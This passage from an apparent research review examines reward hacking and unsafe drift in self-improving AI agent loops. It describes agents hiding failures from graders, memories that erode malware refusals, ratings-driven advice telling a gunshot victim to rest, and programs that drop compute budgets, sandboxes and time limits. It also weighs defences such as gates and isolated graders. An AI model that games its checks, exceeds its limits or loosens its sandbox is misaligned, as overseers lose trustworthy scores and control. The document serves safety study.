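An earlier workshop paper by the same four researchers, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, followed three models through 100 steps of optimization on 43 GPU kernels and 10 algorithm puzzles. It counts a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the real one did not. On the kernels, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. The AIDE² kernel runs stopped near the beginning of that range of steps.

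The paper also tests a remedy called retrospection. The agent rereads the history of its run and judges whether it has been exploiting the benchmark, and the loop passes any warning on to later prompts. The full text, which Zhao and colleagues reprint with *SpecBench*, gives these rates of reward hacking:

| When the agent reviews its run | GPU kernels | Algorithm puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
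| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after 15% of steps reduced cheating on kernels, but the drop may be noise, since reviewing after 10% or 20% had no effect and there is no clear reason why 15% would differ. Reviewing after every new best score gave the lowest cheating rate on kernels and the highest on puzzles. With self-criticism, selection still depends on the public score, and on this evidence self-criticism does not reliably reduce cheating.

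### How much of a scaffold's gain survives?

A scaffold's score can also be inflated because the search fitted it to particular tasks or had many chances to succeed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, argue that earlier studies of scaffold search did not rule out either explanation. They gave several methods the same budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the 89 command-line tasks that Meta-Harness used, and averaged the results over three models.

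When the methods could use the benchmark's tests, the starting scaffold solved 67.6% of tasks in one attempt and the evolved scaffold solved 69.7%. Running the starting scaffold five times and keeping any attempt that passed solved 82.0%. The evolution method reached 79.0%, even when credited with every task it solved at any point in the search. When no tests were available, the evolved scaffold scored 67.4%, below the starting scaffold's 68.2%. Five independent attempts, with the model picking the best, scored 72.3%.

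Keeping whichever attempt passes requires the tests, which a user with a new task rarely has, and takes five attempts every time. A good scaffold, once built, needs no repeated attempts. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the value of scaffolds than about published gains, some of which may come from repeated attempts. It also covers one evolution method, with one component switched off, over only five rounds.

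Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that the gains generalized poorly to held-out tasks. Long games were an exception. Adapting the scaffold to each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on EdgeBench, which also includes games. Games give detailed feedback and leave more room for improvement.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) guard against memorization differently in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. Their agents work through a stream of tasks, and the loop scores each task before using it to update the scaffold, so memorizing a task can't raise the score on it. On SWE-bench Verified, updates raised the score of the mid-sized model Qwen3-235B by 19.3 points but that of Claude Opus 4.6 by only 2.6. Both figures come from the best of three proposers, which inflates them slightly.

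When legitimate edits to a strong model's scaffold raise its score by only two or three points, even a modest exploit will raise it more. A loop around a frontier model may therefore need a more reliable grader than a loop around a weaker model, even if the frontier model cheats less often on its own.

Lin and colleagues found that the choice of proposer made little difference to performance. Across seven models, from the small Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6, the average gain from their updates varied by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On one task, Qwen and Opus wrote nearly the same procedure, and either version let an Opus agent solve it. If this holds elsewhere, designers could choose a proposer that rarely writes exploits without losing much performance. The study did not measure cheating, so it's unclear whether smaller proposers write fewer exploits.

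### Statistical gates

AIDE² accepts any rewrite that beats the best grade so far, however slightly. Its seven accepted rewrites raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, an average of about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so AIDE² may have accepted some rewrites by luck.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which a language model diagnoses failures and writes patches but ordinary code decides whether to accept them. The code rejects any patch that changes the measurement system, reruns tasks that failed because of infrastructure problems, and checks that the patch actually took effect. It then compares the old and new versions on the same tasks and requires a gain of more than two standard errors.

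In the invented bug-fixing example, the tool that runs the project's tests fixed eight more bugs and broke two, a net gain of six. If each of those ten changes were a coin flip, the net gain would have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. The rule requires a gain of more than two standard deviations, about 6.3, so the tool narrowly fails. The settings file that skipped slow tests raised the score by 15. If all 15 changes went the same way, that gain is almost four standard deviations, so the exploit passes easily.

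After the search, the loop scores the chosen scaffold once on a sealed test. On the benchmarks where the gain passed the test, it was 9 to 15.5 points, or 86% to 147% of the gain in training. Counting only those benchmarks favors high figures, and any figure above 100% must be partly noise. Still, the result suggests that strict acceptance can limit overfitting. *HarnessBank* (2026), a later version of the paper, also ends the search after a set number of rounds or when several rounds in a row add nothing to the archive, which limits the chances for a lucky patch.

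Each additional test is another chance to accept a useless rewrite. A useless rewrite has about a 2.3% chance of passing a two-standard-error test, so over 99 useless rewrites, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets a risk budget for the whole run and requires each rewrite to show an improvement within its share of that risk. If a designer allowed a 5% total risk and split it equally over 99 rewrites, each would need a gain of about 3.3 standard errors. In the bug-fixing example, a tool that fixed ten more bugs and broke none would still fail. Strict gates reject real improvements unless the loop does more test runs. Wu and colleagues studied this trade-off in numerical and synthetic experiments, so it is not yet known how well the method works with real agents.

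### Critics and fixed safeguards

A statistical gate uses only scores, so some designs add a reviewer that reads the edit. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a separate agent checks every changed file before the loop accepts an update. It rejects the update if a language model judges that the file contains failed questions with their answers, or if the file has gained too many worked examples.

These checks are designed to detect memorization, so they would probably not catch the Darwin Gödel Machine's Agent 114, which changed the format of its log without adding answers or examples. A critic can look only for the forms of cheating its designers thought of, unless they give it a broader instruction. With a broader instruction, it will probably raise more false alarms, as the auditors of released runs did.

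*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) puts every safeguard in parts of the system the agent can't modify. The safeguards include isolated environments, limited network access for the proposer, a check that accepts only edits to the scaffold, and a scan of evaluation runs for reward hacking. The paper also recommends that people review the evolved code before use. The Darwin Gödel Machine cheated more often when its checking functions were visible. This is some informal evidence for keeping the proposer away from the grader, and the precaution takes little effort.

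### Safety as a second score

A loop could also select for safety directly. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests adding safety tests to the benchmark and requiring each new agent to pass them before it writes the next version. Rosser and Foerster's AgentBreeder searches over scaffolds with safety as a second objective.

How the loop combines capability and safety scores strongly affects whether unsafe versions survive. If the loop keeps versions on a Pareto frontier, a capable but unsafe version can survive alongside safer ones, and later versions can be built from it. A minimum safety score removes versions that fall below it. With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in capability can offset a loss of safety.

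Safety scores have gaps, as other scores do. An agent that refuses every request may look very safe on a test of harmful requests. Such a test also doesn't show whether an agent has altered its own logs, so a loop meant to reduce tampering would have to measure tampering.

### Changing the grader, or dropping it

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. The objective stays fixed within each stage of the search, so that scores are comparable, but can change between stages. An exploit that depends on one grader's quirk may stop working when the grader changes. The danger is that agents and evaluators adapt to each other, which HASE limits by checking its grader repairs against an outside grader. The Red Queen system outperformed a fixed-objective baseline on two coding benchmarks, but this doesn't show whether its agents gamed their evaluators less.

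*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) describes ELITE, a loop that uses no benchmark scores or other task results. In each round, a model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. It implements each one in a separate copy of the current agent, compares the seven resulting programs, and writes one new agent that combines the parts that fit together. Fixed checks confirm that the new agent runs and can call its tools.

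They compared ELITE with the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which judges a lineage by how well its descendants perform. Both selected on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. The table shows success rates on those same 60 tasks and on parts of two other benchmarks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and averaging three runs of each loop:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
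|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks they selected on and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. The gains on Pro are weak evidence of overfitting, because ELITE gained nearly as much there without using any results from that benchmark. The starting scaffold probably had faults that lowered its score most on Pro, and fixing them would have helped any loop. The stronger evidence is that ELITE also improved on the other two benchmarks, while the DGM and HGM barely did. An ablation also suggests overfitting. A version of ELITE that tested its seven programs on 30 of the Pro tasks and kept the best scored 91.7% on Pro but only 70.0% and 62.0% on the other two, though this was a single run.

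ELITE's own weakness is that no score catches a bad judgment. In one run, two of the five accepted updates made the agent worse. Without the fixed checks, the final agents scored below the starting agent on all three benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues compared performance and did not measure cheating. Still, ELITE removes one of the conditions for unintended cheating, because its loop does not use scores to decide which versions to keep. Any cheating by its agents would have to come from the model that wrote them or from an accident. Running the kernel test on ELITE's agents and the DGM's, with the same model in both, would give a first estimate of how much selection adds to cheating.

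## Can the system misbehave when its model, tested alone, does not?

Experiments with memory and workflows suggest that a model that has passed its safety tests often doesn't make a safe agent after a loop has rebuilt the scaffold around it. They give weaker evidence about the cause, and whether a safe model makes a safe agent also depends on what "well behaved" means.

### Three meanings of "well behaved"

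In the weakest sense, a model is well-behaved if it passes safety tests on its own, refusing nearly all harmful requests sent with a short standard prompt. An outer loop can still build a badly behaved system around such a model because the tests cover only one kind of input. For example, an agent with a memory may receive a request x, retrieve related notes M(x), and send the model the longer prompt [x; M(x)]. A model that reliably refuses x may comply with [x; M(x)], even though its weights are the same.

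A model can also be called well behaved if it faithfully follows harmless instructions. This offers little protection, because the model will also follow instructions that a loop has written badly. If the instructions are to get high customer ratings and the notes show that refunds earn them, an obedient model will hand out refunds.

The strongest reading of "does not misbehave" is that the model has no bad aims. The system around it can still do harm by mistake, or through code the model never sees, like the invented settings file that skipped slow tests. But a set of test questions can't confirm that a model has no bad aims, so experiments can show only that models with good test results sometimes end up in systems that misbehave.

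### Cheats, blunders and bad combinations

A harmful change to a scaffold can arise in three ways. The proposer may work out that a change will raise the score without improving the work, and make it anyway. It may make an honest mistake that happens to raise the score, so selection keeps it. Or every part may do its own job properly, but the combination causes harm.

The invented bug-fixing agent could go wrong in each of these ways. The proposer might read the grader, notice that skipped tests don't count as failures, and skip the tests that the agent usually fails. Or the proposer might skip slow tests merely to save time. Or one version might add a tool that deletes temporary files, and a later version might start saving its failure logs among them. Each change is sensible alone, but together they erase the record of every failure.

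These causes need different remedies. A more honest proposer would prevent only deliberate cheating. A better grader would stop the loop from rewarding many cheats and blunders, but it could miss bad combinations of components that don't affect the score. Catching those requires testing the assembled system.

Readers often can't tell from the finished code whether an agent cheated or made a mistake. The DGM's Agent 114, which removed the markers its score depended on, fits either explanation, and the audit of released runs deliberately did not assess intent. The best-controlled experiments examine bad combinations of model and scaffold, and most of them use agents that accumulate memories instead of loops that choose between versions. They therefore test whether a changed scaffold can make a frozen model misbehave, which is only part of the case against outer loops.

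### Refusals that fade as memory grows

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. It looks for misevolution in agents that update their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Updates to memory, tools or workflow leave the model itself unchanged.

The largest fall in refusals they measured, in percentage points, was in SE-Agent, a coding agent that extracts strategies from its past attempts and, in this test, ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through 50 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified over three rounds, saving what it learned, and the share of bugs it solved rose from 46% to 60%.

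The researchers then gave the model the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen, once with a one-line prompt and once with the saved strategies and memories added. GPT-4o graded each response from 0, for a clear refusal, to 10, for working malware. With the additions, the refusal rate fell from 99.4% (159 requests) to 54.4% (87), and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. On the remaining quarter of requests, the model neither refused nor fully succeeded, probably because it wrote incomplete or irrelevant code.

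The agent had learned only from ordinary bug fixing, so it would be surprising if the content of its memories weakened the model's refusals of malware requests. The second prompt was also much longer, and it invited the model to use past successes to complete the current task. Either difference might have weakened the refusals, whatever the memories contained.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more carefully in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They used seven frozen models, from the small Qwen3-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable routines from a fixed set of past tasks, while ReasoningBank adds new lessons as the agent works. All the memories came from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful tasks.

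With Agent Workflow Memory, the attack success rate rose for every model on all three safety benchmarks. The rises were 6 to 14 points on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, and only 2 to 7 points on another web benchmark. With ReasoningBank, the researchers also ran a control in which they removed the memories and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. These are the BrowserART results:

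| Model | No memory | With memories | Longer instructions, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Each point is one task, so Claude's five-point rise alone could be luck. The pattern across models is much harder to explain as luck, and it makes length an unlikely cause.

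The control isn't quite neutral, though. GPT-4o padded the instructions with details and constraints while preserving the safety requirements, so the padding may have encouraged caution. On the household benchmark, two of the five models became safer with the padding than they were at the start. Irrelevant filler, such as pages from an encyclopedia, would have been a cleaner control.

To learn why harmless memories had this effect, human annotators examined cases where adding memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of these, the memories supplied steps for completing a task. Some steps were generic, such as opening a container and placing an object in it, and others were dangerous only in certain settings, such as lighting a flame. A record of completed harmless tasks contains many examples of acting and few of declining. The attack success rate rose further when the household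 agents retrieved seven or nine memories instead of one or three.

In the remaining cases, which made up 18% to 39% of the unsafe changes in the household tasks depending on the model, the memories corrected the format of the model's output. Those models had looked safe partly because they could not produce a valid plan, so the test without memory overstated how well they behaved.

When the researchers added examples of GPT-4o refusing harmful tasks to the agent's memory, the attack success rate rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references and make its own decision. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of what it had lost.

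Shao and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. The later paper appeared in 2026, but its seven models also predate that year. Developers now train models for long tasks with stored notes, so newer models may be more resistant, but neither study can show whether they are.

### Repeating whatever earned a high rating

A frozen model can also learn from its context how to game a score, a behavior researchers call in-context reward hacking. Pan and colleagues gave early demonstrations in 2024, studying feedback within the model's context and models that repeatedly refine their own answers. Wahi cites this work as evidence that models can exploit a reward without any weight update. Within one conversation, this may spoil a single answer, but if the lesson enters a stored prompt or memory, it can spoil every later answer that draws on it.

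Shao and colleagues tested the stored version with 40 invented cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100. The memory listed how often each action had succeeded, with examples of successes and failures. The model then answered a new user.

In one medical case, the memory listed a 1% success rate for sending people to the emergency room, and its examples included a patient who complained bitterly about a false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Pro told a new user who had been shot in the chest to rest and breathe deeply, and cited the success rates as justification.

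Without the memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer in any of the 40 cases. With the memory, the unsafe rate averaged 71.8%. The table gives the number of unsafe answers in one of the three runs, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed closely with a human judge:

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |
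| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |

Shao and colleagues write that leading models took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, which is true on average, but GPT-5 did so in 35%. They suggest that the rates were lower in finance and medicine because the high stakes there trigger a model's safety training more strongly. This explanation fits finance better than medicine, where every model gave at least six unsafe answers.

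This is a fairly clear example of a harmful combination. The memory records ratings, the prompt sets high ratings as the goal, and the model follows its instructions, so a model that ignored them would have done less harm.

The researchers wrote these memories by hand, however, and made them extremely lopsided. The experiment therefore measures how models respond to a bad memory, but not how often an agent would build one. In a simulation that partly addresses this limitation, a customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B built its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers, and the researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behavior stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

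One simulation can't show how common such collapses are, and its scoring may have made a collapse likely. The evaluator prompt that Shao and colleagues publish comes from a sales version and gives a high score only if the agent lies about the product. Real customers would sometimes reward an agent for the wrong thing, but rarely so consistently.

### Harmless steps in a workflow

The experiment closest to a true outer loop used AFlow, which selects workflows by score. Shao and colleagues started with a one-step workflow in which Qwen2.5-72B answers a programming question, and ran 20 rounds of search on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. The final workflow generates three answers independently and has the model choose one. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

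This workflow has nothing to do with malware, yet the refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. One request was for a program that takes commands from a remote server and sends spam. Two of the three answers only printed a message about contacting the server, while the third contained code to contact it. The selection step picked the third because it matched the description best, and choosing the best match is a good rule for ordinary programming.

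If the model refused each of the three tries independently 36.3% of the time, it would refuse all three 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the observed 5.6%. But the researchers ran the model with little randomness, so its three answers to the same request were probably similar, and the extra tries may explain only part of the fall in refusals. AFlow can also rewrite the prompts in a workflow, and the researchers didn't test the extra tries separately. Adding a safety reminder to the choosing step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

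The model in this experiment refused barely a third of the malware requests when tested alone, so the workflow made an existing fault worse. If a model complied with only 0.6% of such requests, three independent tries would produce at least one compliant answer 1.8% of the time, and 100 tries would do so 45% of the time. Workflows that generate many answers and choose the most complete one need a much more reliable model than workflows that generate one.

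A model "tested alone" always has some prompt around it, and the choice of prompt can change its refusal rate. In a separate comparison, Shao and colleagues gave the same model a memory instead of a new workflow, and its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. In the workflow comparison, the model had started at 36.3%. Some of the gap between the starting rates may be chance, but the prompts probably differed too.

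Stored tools can cause a similar problem. In one example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, and it was adequate for that task. The agent later reused the tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes, which together can identify a patient. In another example, a tool checked whether a web address belonged to a trusted site by comparing only the end of the address, so a malicious site with a similar ending passed.

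Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, agents behaved unsafely on the second task 65.5% of the time on average. The researchers report no rate for agents that attempted the second task without a stored tool. Models often write insecure code from scratch, so reusing a stored tool may have raised this figure a lot or very little.

### Is the fault the model's?

In most of these cases, a language model wrote the harmful text or code. Gemini 2.5 Pro told a shooting victim to breathe deeply, and Qwen3-Coder wrote the malware. In most outer loops, a model also writes the changes to the scaffold. A critic could therefore argue that the model was already capable of the bad behavior and that the scaffold only brought it out.

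The differences between models support this objection. Given the same 40 memories, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 39 unsafe answers and GPT-5 gave 14. Shao and colleagues describe a similar gunshot case in which Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call emergency services at once. It noted that such advice had received low ratings but reasoned that safety had to come before satisfaction. Better training could probably bring other models closer to this behavior.

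Tests of the model alone did not reveal the fault. Qwen3-Coder refused 159 of 160 requests for malware, and all seven models gave safe answers in all 40 cases when they had no memory. A developer who relied on those results would have approved the systems. For release decisions, a test that misses the problem is a serious failure whether the fault lies with the model or the scaffold.

This reply is sound but limited. The test with handwritten memories only added text to a model's prompt. No loop ran, and anyone could run the same test before building an agent. The models were predictable once somebody had thought of the right input, but nobody can list in advance every memory, prompt and workflow that a loop might produce. Testing the model with a range of misleading memories would help, but developers would still need to retest the assembled agent as its scaffold changes.

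Ordinary safety tests also reveal little about a proposer. They mainly check whether a model refuses harmful requests, but a proposer receives a harmless one, to improve an agent. A model could refuse every request for malware and still write a change that hides errors from a grader. A test for this behavior would put the model in the proposer's position, with a flawed grader it could exploit.

The objection fails when no model's judgment is involved in producing the harm. In digital evolution, for example, random changes and selection produced cheating without any language model. Cases from modern loops are harder to interpret, because a capable model wrote nearly every change and might have foreseen its effect.

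### Experiments that would separate the causes

An ablation that changes one part of a loop and leaves the rest alone could show which cause is at work. Each cause predicts a different pattern of results:

| What the experimenter changes | Knowing cheats | Kept blunders | Bad combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer can't see the score or the grader | Become rarer | Stay about as common | Stay about as common |
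| Random edits replace the proposer | Disappear | Continue | Continue if the edits can produce the same parts |
| Another model acts as proposer | Vary with how readily the model cheats | Vary with how often it makes mistakes | Change little |
| Another model runs inside the finished scaffold | The cheat stays in the code | The blunder stays in the code | The harm may shrink, grow or vanish |
| The loop uses a different score | New cheats fit the new score | Selection keeps different blunders | Little change if the harm never affected the score |

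These are expectations, and real results would be messier, since one run can contain all three causes.

A proposer blinded to the grader still sees logs of the agent's work, and the loop still selects on the score. The DGM's agents cheated more often when they could see the checking functions, which suggests they cheated knowingly. Blinding is hard to do cleanly because logs often reveal how the grader works, but a proposer without logs may write worse changes of every kind. A fair comparison would therefore count cheats as a share of all accepted changes.

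Random edits have no intent behind them. An experimenter could delete lines of the scaffold or reorder its steps, but most such edits would break the program, so the loop would need far more attempts. It would be better to take changes that a model wrote for an unrelated agent and apply them at random where they fit. The code would still work, and the model could not have aimed its changes at this grader.

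Seven models received the same handwritten memories, which partly tests the effect of swapping the model inside a scaffold. All seven behaved worse than they had without memories, but their unsafe answers ranged from 14 to 39, which suggests that both the memories and the choice of model mattered. Nobody has published the corresponding test for Agent 114, in which several models would try to fix the same invented-tool problem.

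The best evidence on changing the score comes from *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* by Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025). They ran the prompt optimizer TextGrad with GPT-4.1 both optimizing the prompt and answering the requests. Each run had 50 steps of harmful requests, and they measured the attack success rate on 300 other harmful requests. They reported the highest rate at any step minus the starting rate.

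When the score measured helpfulness, the attack success rate never exceeded its starting level, and the reported change was a fall of 2 percentage points. After the first batch of requests, the optimizer rewrote the prompt to put safety first without being asked. When the score measured correctness, the rate rose by 18 points. When it measured harmfulness, the rate rose by 48 points, even though the researchers still told the optimizer to aim for helpfulness. A second optimizer, Trace, raised the rate by 45 points with the harmfulness score.

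The model and the instructions stayed the same, so the score must have caused most of the difference. Safe answers probably scored higher on helpfulness, which would explain why the optimizer moved toward safety under that score and away from it under the others. The setup overstates the danger of ordinary optimization loops, because every training request was harmful and taking the highest of 50 noisy measurements inflates the increases.

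It also leaves the role of selection unclear. TextGrad shows the score to the model that rewrites the prompt, so the score affected the prompt through what that model read. Selecting prompts by score could also steer them, even if the rewriting model never saw the score. Separating these two effects would take a loop that shows the rewriting model one score and selects on another, or one that accepts changes at random.

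The time required may be one reason that nobody has run the full set. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 15% in the share of runs that involve cheating, an experimenter would need about 120 runs of each version of the loop. One DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Prompt optimizers on small tasks finish much sooner, so it is more realistic to start with them, although they can't reproduce tampering that requires an agent to edit its own code.

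## Do optimized agents seek resources, persistence or fewer checks?

The misbehavior described so far mostly depends on a particular grader, memory or workflow. Instrumental behavior would be more general, because extra computing power, longer runs and fewer interruptions help with almost any task. Agents optimized for very different scores might therefore all come to seek them.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that, unless designed otherwise, a capable system with almost any goal would tend to gather resources, protect itself and resist changes to its goal, because each of these makes the goal easier to reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and named it instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals would probably share some intermediate ones. Both arguments apply to a system that has a goal, can foresee what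 would help it reach that goal, and acts accordingly.

### The argument without a goal

In an outer loop, selection could do the work of foresight. Suppose a change gives an agent more time on each task and the agent solves more tasks as a result. The loop keeps the change because of the score, and neither the scaffold nor the model has to want more time. This works under four conditions:

1. The scaffold controls the resource or the check.
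2. More of the resource, or less of the check, raises the score.
3. The proposer sometimes writes such a change, on purpose or by accident.
4. The loop doesn't charge for it.

The invented bug-fixing agent solves 20 of 100 bugs. Suppose a change makes it retry once after each failure, and every attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of success. The agent now solves 36 bugs, more than the 26 it solved with a tool for running tests, but it makes 80 more attempts and is no more likely to fix a bug on any one attempt. If the loop subtracted a point for every four extra attempts, the new version would score 16, below the original's 20.

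Real retries help less, because an agent tends to fail on the same hard tasks each time. In the comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1 described earlier, letting the model choose among five attempts without using the tests added about four points, which is still more than many scaffold edits add.

The argument is weaker for persistence. A system with a long-term goal has a reason to survive, because it can then keep working toward the goal. But an outer loop scores each version on runs that end, and existing afterward adds nothing to the score. Staying in operation helps only within a run, for example when a time limit would otherwise stop the agent before it finishes.

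### Scaffolds that spend more

The best evidence on computing power is secondhand. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an ablation from a system called RRSI, in which an unrestricted search reached the highest score on its own development tasks but gained almost nothing on different benchmarks. The evolved scaffold used more than twice as many tokens per task.

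The result fits the selection argument, but it doesn't show that the extra tokens produced the higher score. According to Shah and Kathrotia, unrestricted searches tend to accumulate long chains of retries, which give the agent more attempts, and narrow task-specific rules, which lengthen the prompt without adding attempts. A breakdown of the added tokens would help separate compute-seeking from clutter.

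Scaffolds can become cheaper when the search takes cost into account. *HarnessPro* (2026) describes a search that weighs performance against cost and offers three scaffolds, one that favors low cost, one that favors performance and one in between. It reports that scores rose while costs fell on three benchmarks. Whether spending grows therefore seems to depend on what the score leaves out. Selection and a system that deliberately pursued the score would both produce this pattern, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

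A scaffold that costs more may still be worth using. Shah and Kathrotia recommend comparing it with the starting scaffold at an equal budget, as in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 comparison, to find out whether it does anything besides increase spending.

### A longer time limit

An older system, The AI Scientist, tried to get more time for its experiments even though no outer loop had optimized it. This 2024 system from Sakana AI and academic collaborators uses language models to propose machine-learning ideas, write and run the experiments, and draft papers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

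The paper gives no count, and it doesn't say whether the model understood the limit as a rule or as an ordinary setting. Programmers often fix a timeout by raising the limit, and the model had probably seen many examples of this in training. The limit was also in code the model could edit, and the developers say the system had very little isolation from the rest of the computer.

The same runs also used far more of other resources. In one, the system saved a copy of its results at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. This was more likely a mistake than an attempt to acquire storage, since the extra copies did nothing for the experiment. *The AI Scientist* also reports that the loose setup had some unexpected benefits. The developers had forgotten to create an output folder for one set of experiments, and the system noticed and fixed the error in every successful run.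 A system that can repair its environment can often also loosen the environment's limits, because both may require only an edit to the same files.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected AI behavior and mostly leaves out staged tests of misconduct. It distinguishes systems that game a signal from those that break the constraints of their environment. Extending a time limit belongs in the second group. Like the anecdotes from digital evolution, these accounts show that such behavior can happen, but not how often it does.

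The AI Scientist's edits are relevant to only one part of the selection argument, that a model may propose loosening a limit without being asked. No loop selected these edits by score.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

An earlier system shows the selection step as well. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built a program that rewrites itself with the help of a frozen GPT-4. They call such a program an improver. It takes a scoring function u, a starting solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution:

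s′ = I(u, s, L).

The first version, the seed improver, asks the model for several better versions of s and returns the one with the highest score. To judge an improver, the researchers average the scores of the solutions it produces on n practice tasks:

û(I) = (1/n) Σ u(I(u, s, L)).

They call this the meta-utility, since it scores the program that improves solutions instead of scoring one solution directly. In each round, the current improver receives its own code as the solution and û as the scoring function, so the next improver is

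Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The main test was a puzzle with strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the solution must predict the labels of new strings. Over five runs with GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose during the first three rounds. The researchers then tested one of the better improvers, from the fourth round, on five other problems. It beat the seed improver on all five, and on one logic problem the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%.

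The researchers limited how often an improver could call the model, how many answers it could request per call, and how often it could check a score. At first they wrote the limits into the seed improver's prompt, but later versions often dropped them, describing the change as a simplification. When nothing strictly enforced the limits, most of the early programs still stayed within them. But the programs that did not performed better, so the improver selected them.

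This is the closest match to the selection argument in any of these studies. Most proposals stayed within the budget, but selection favored the ones that exceeded it. Zelikman and colleagues give no counts, so the strength of the effect is unknown. They also can't tell whether the model meant to exceed the budget, though selection would have favored such programs either way.

The researchers responded by describing the limits alongside the scoring function and enforcing them in the code that gives access to the model. At least one proposal then tried to create new access to the model with a larger allowance.

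### How often the code dropped its sandbox

The same researchers also tested a sandbox, a restricted environment for running generated code, as a safety check. They had the model rewrite the seed improver 10,000 times and used a text search to count the rewrites that appeared to run code outside the sandbox.

GPT-4 produced 42 such rewrites, or 0.42%, and the weaker GPT-3.5 produced 12, or 0.12%. When the seed included a warning not to change the sandbox setting, the counts rose to 46 and 17. These increases could be due to chance, but the warning clearly didn't stop the rewrites. In the rewrites that the researchers read, the model gave efficiency or a similar reason for the change, and none of its plans mentioned anything malicious.

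Each rewrite started from the same seed, with no selection between them, so the rates measure only how often the model proposes dropping the sandbox. At GPT-4's rate, 100 independent rewrites would have about a 34% chance of including at least one such change (1 − 0.9958¹⁰⁰). The loop would then have to select it. Dropping a sandbox raises the score only if the sandbox was blocking something useful. The paper doesn't report how these rewrites scored, whereas the budget violations did score better.

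The text search was crude and could count harmless code as a violation or miss a violation written in another form. The models date from 2023, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. Newer models may respect a warning more often, but they are also better at noticing which restrictions slow them down.

### Which checks would a loop remove?

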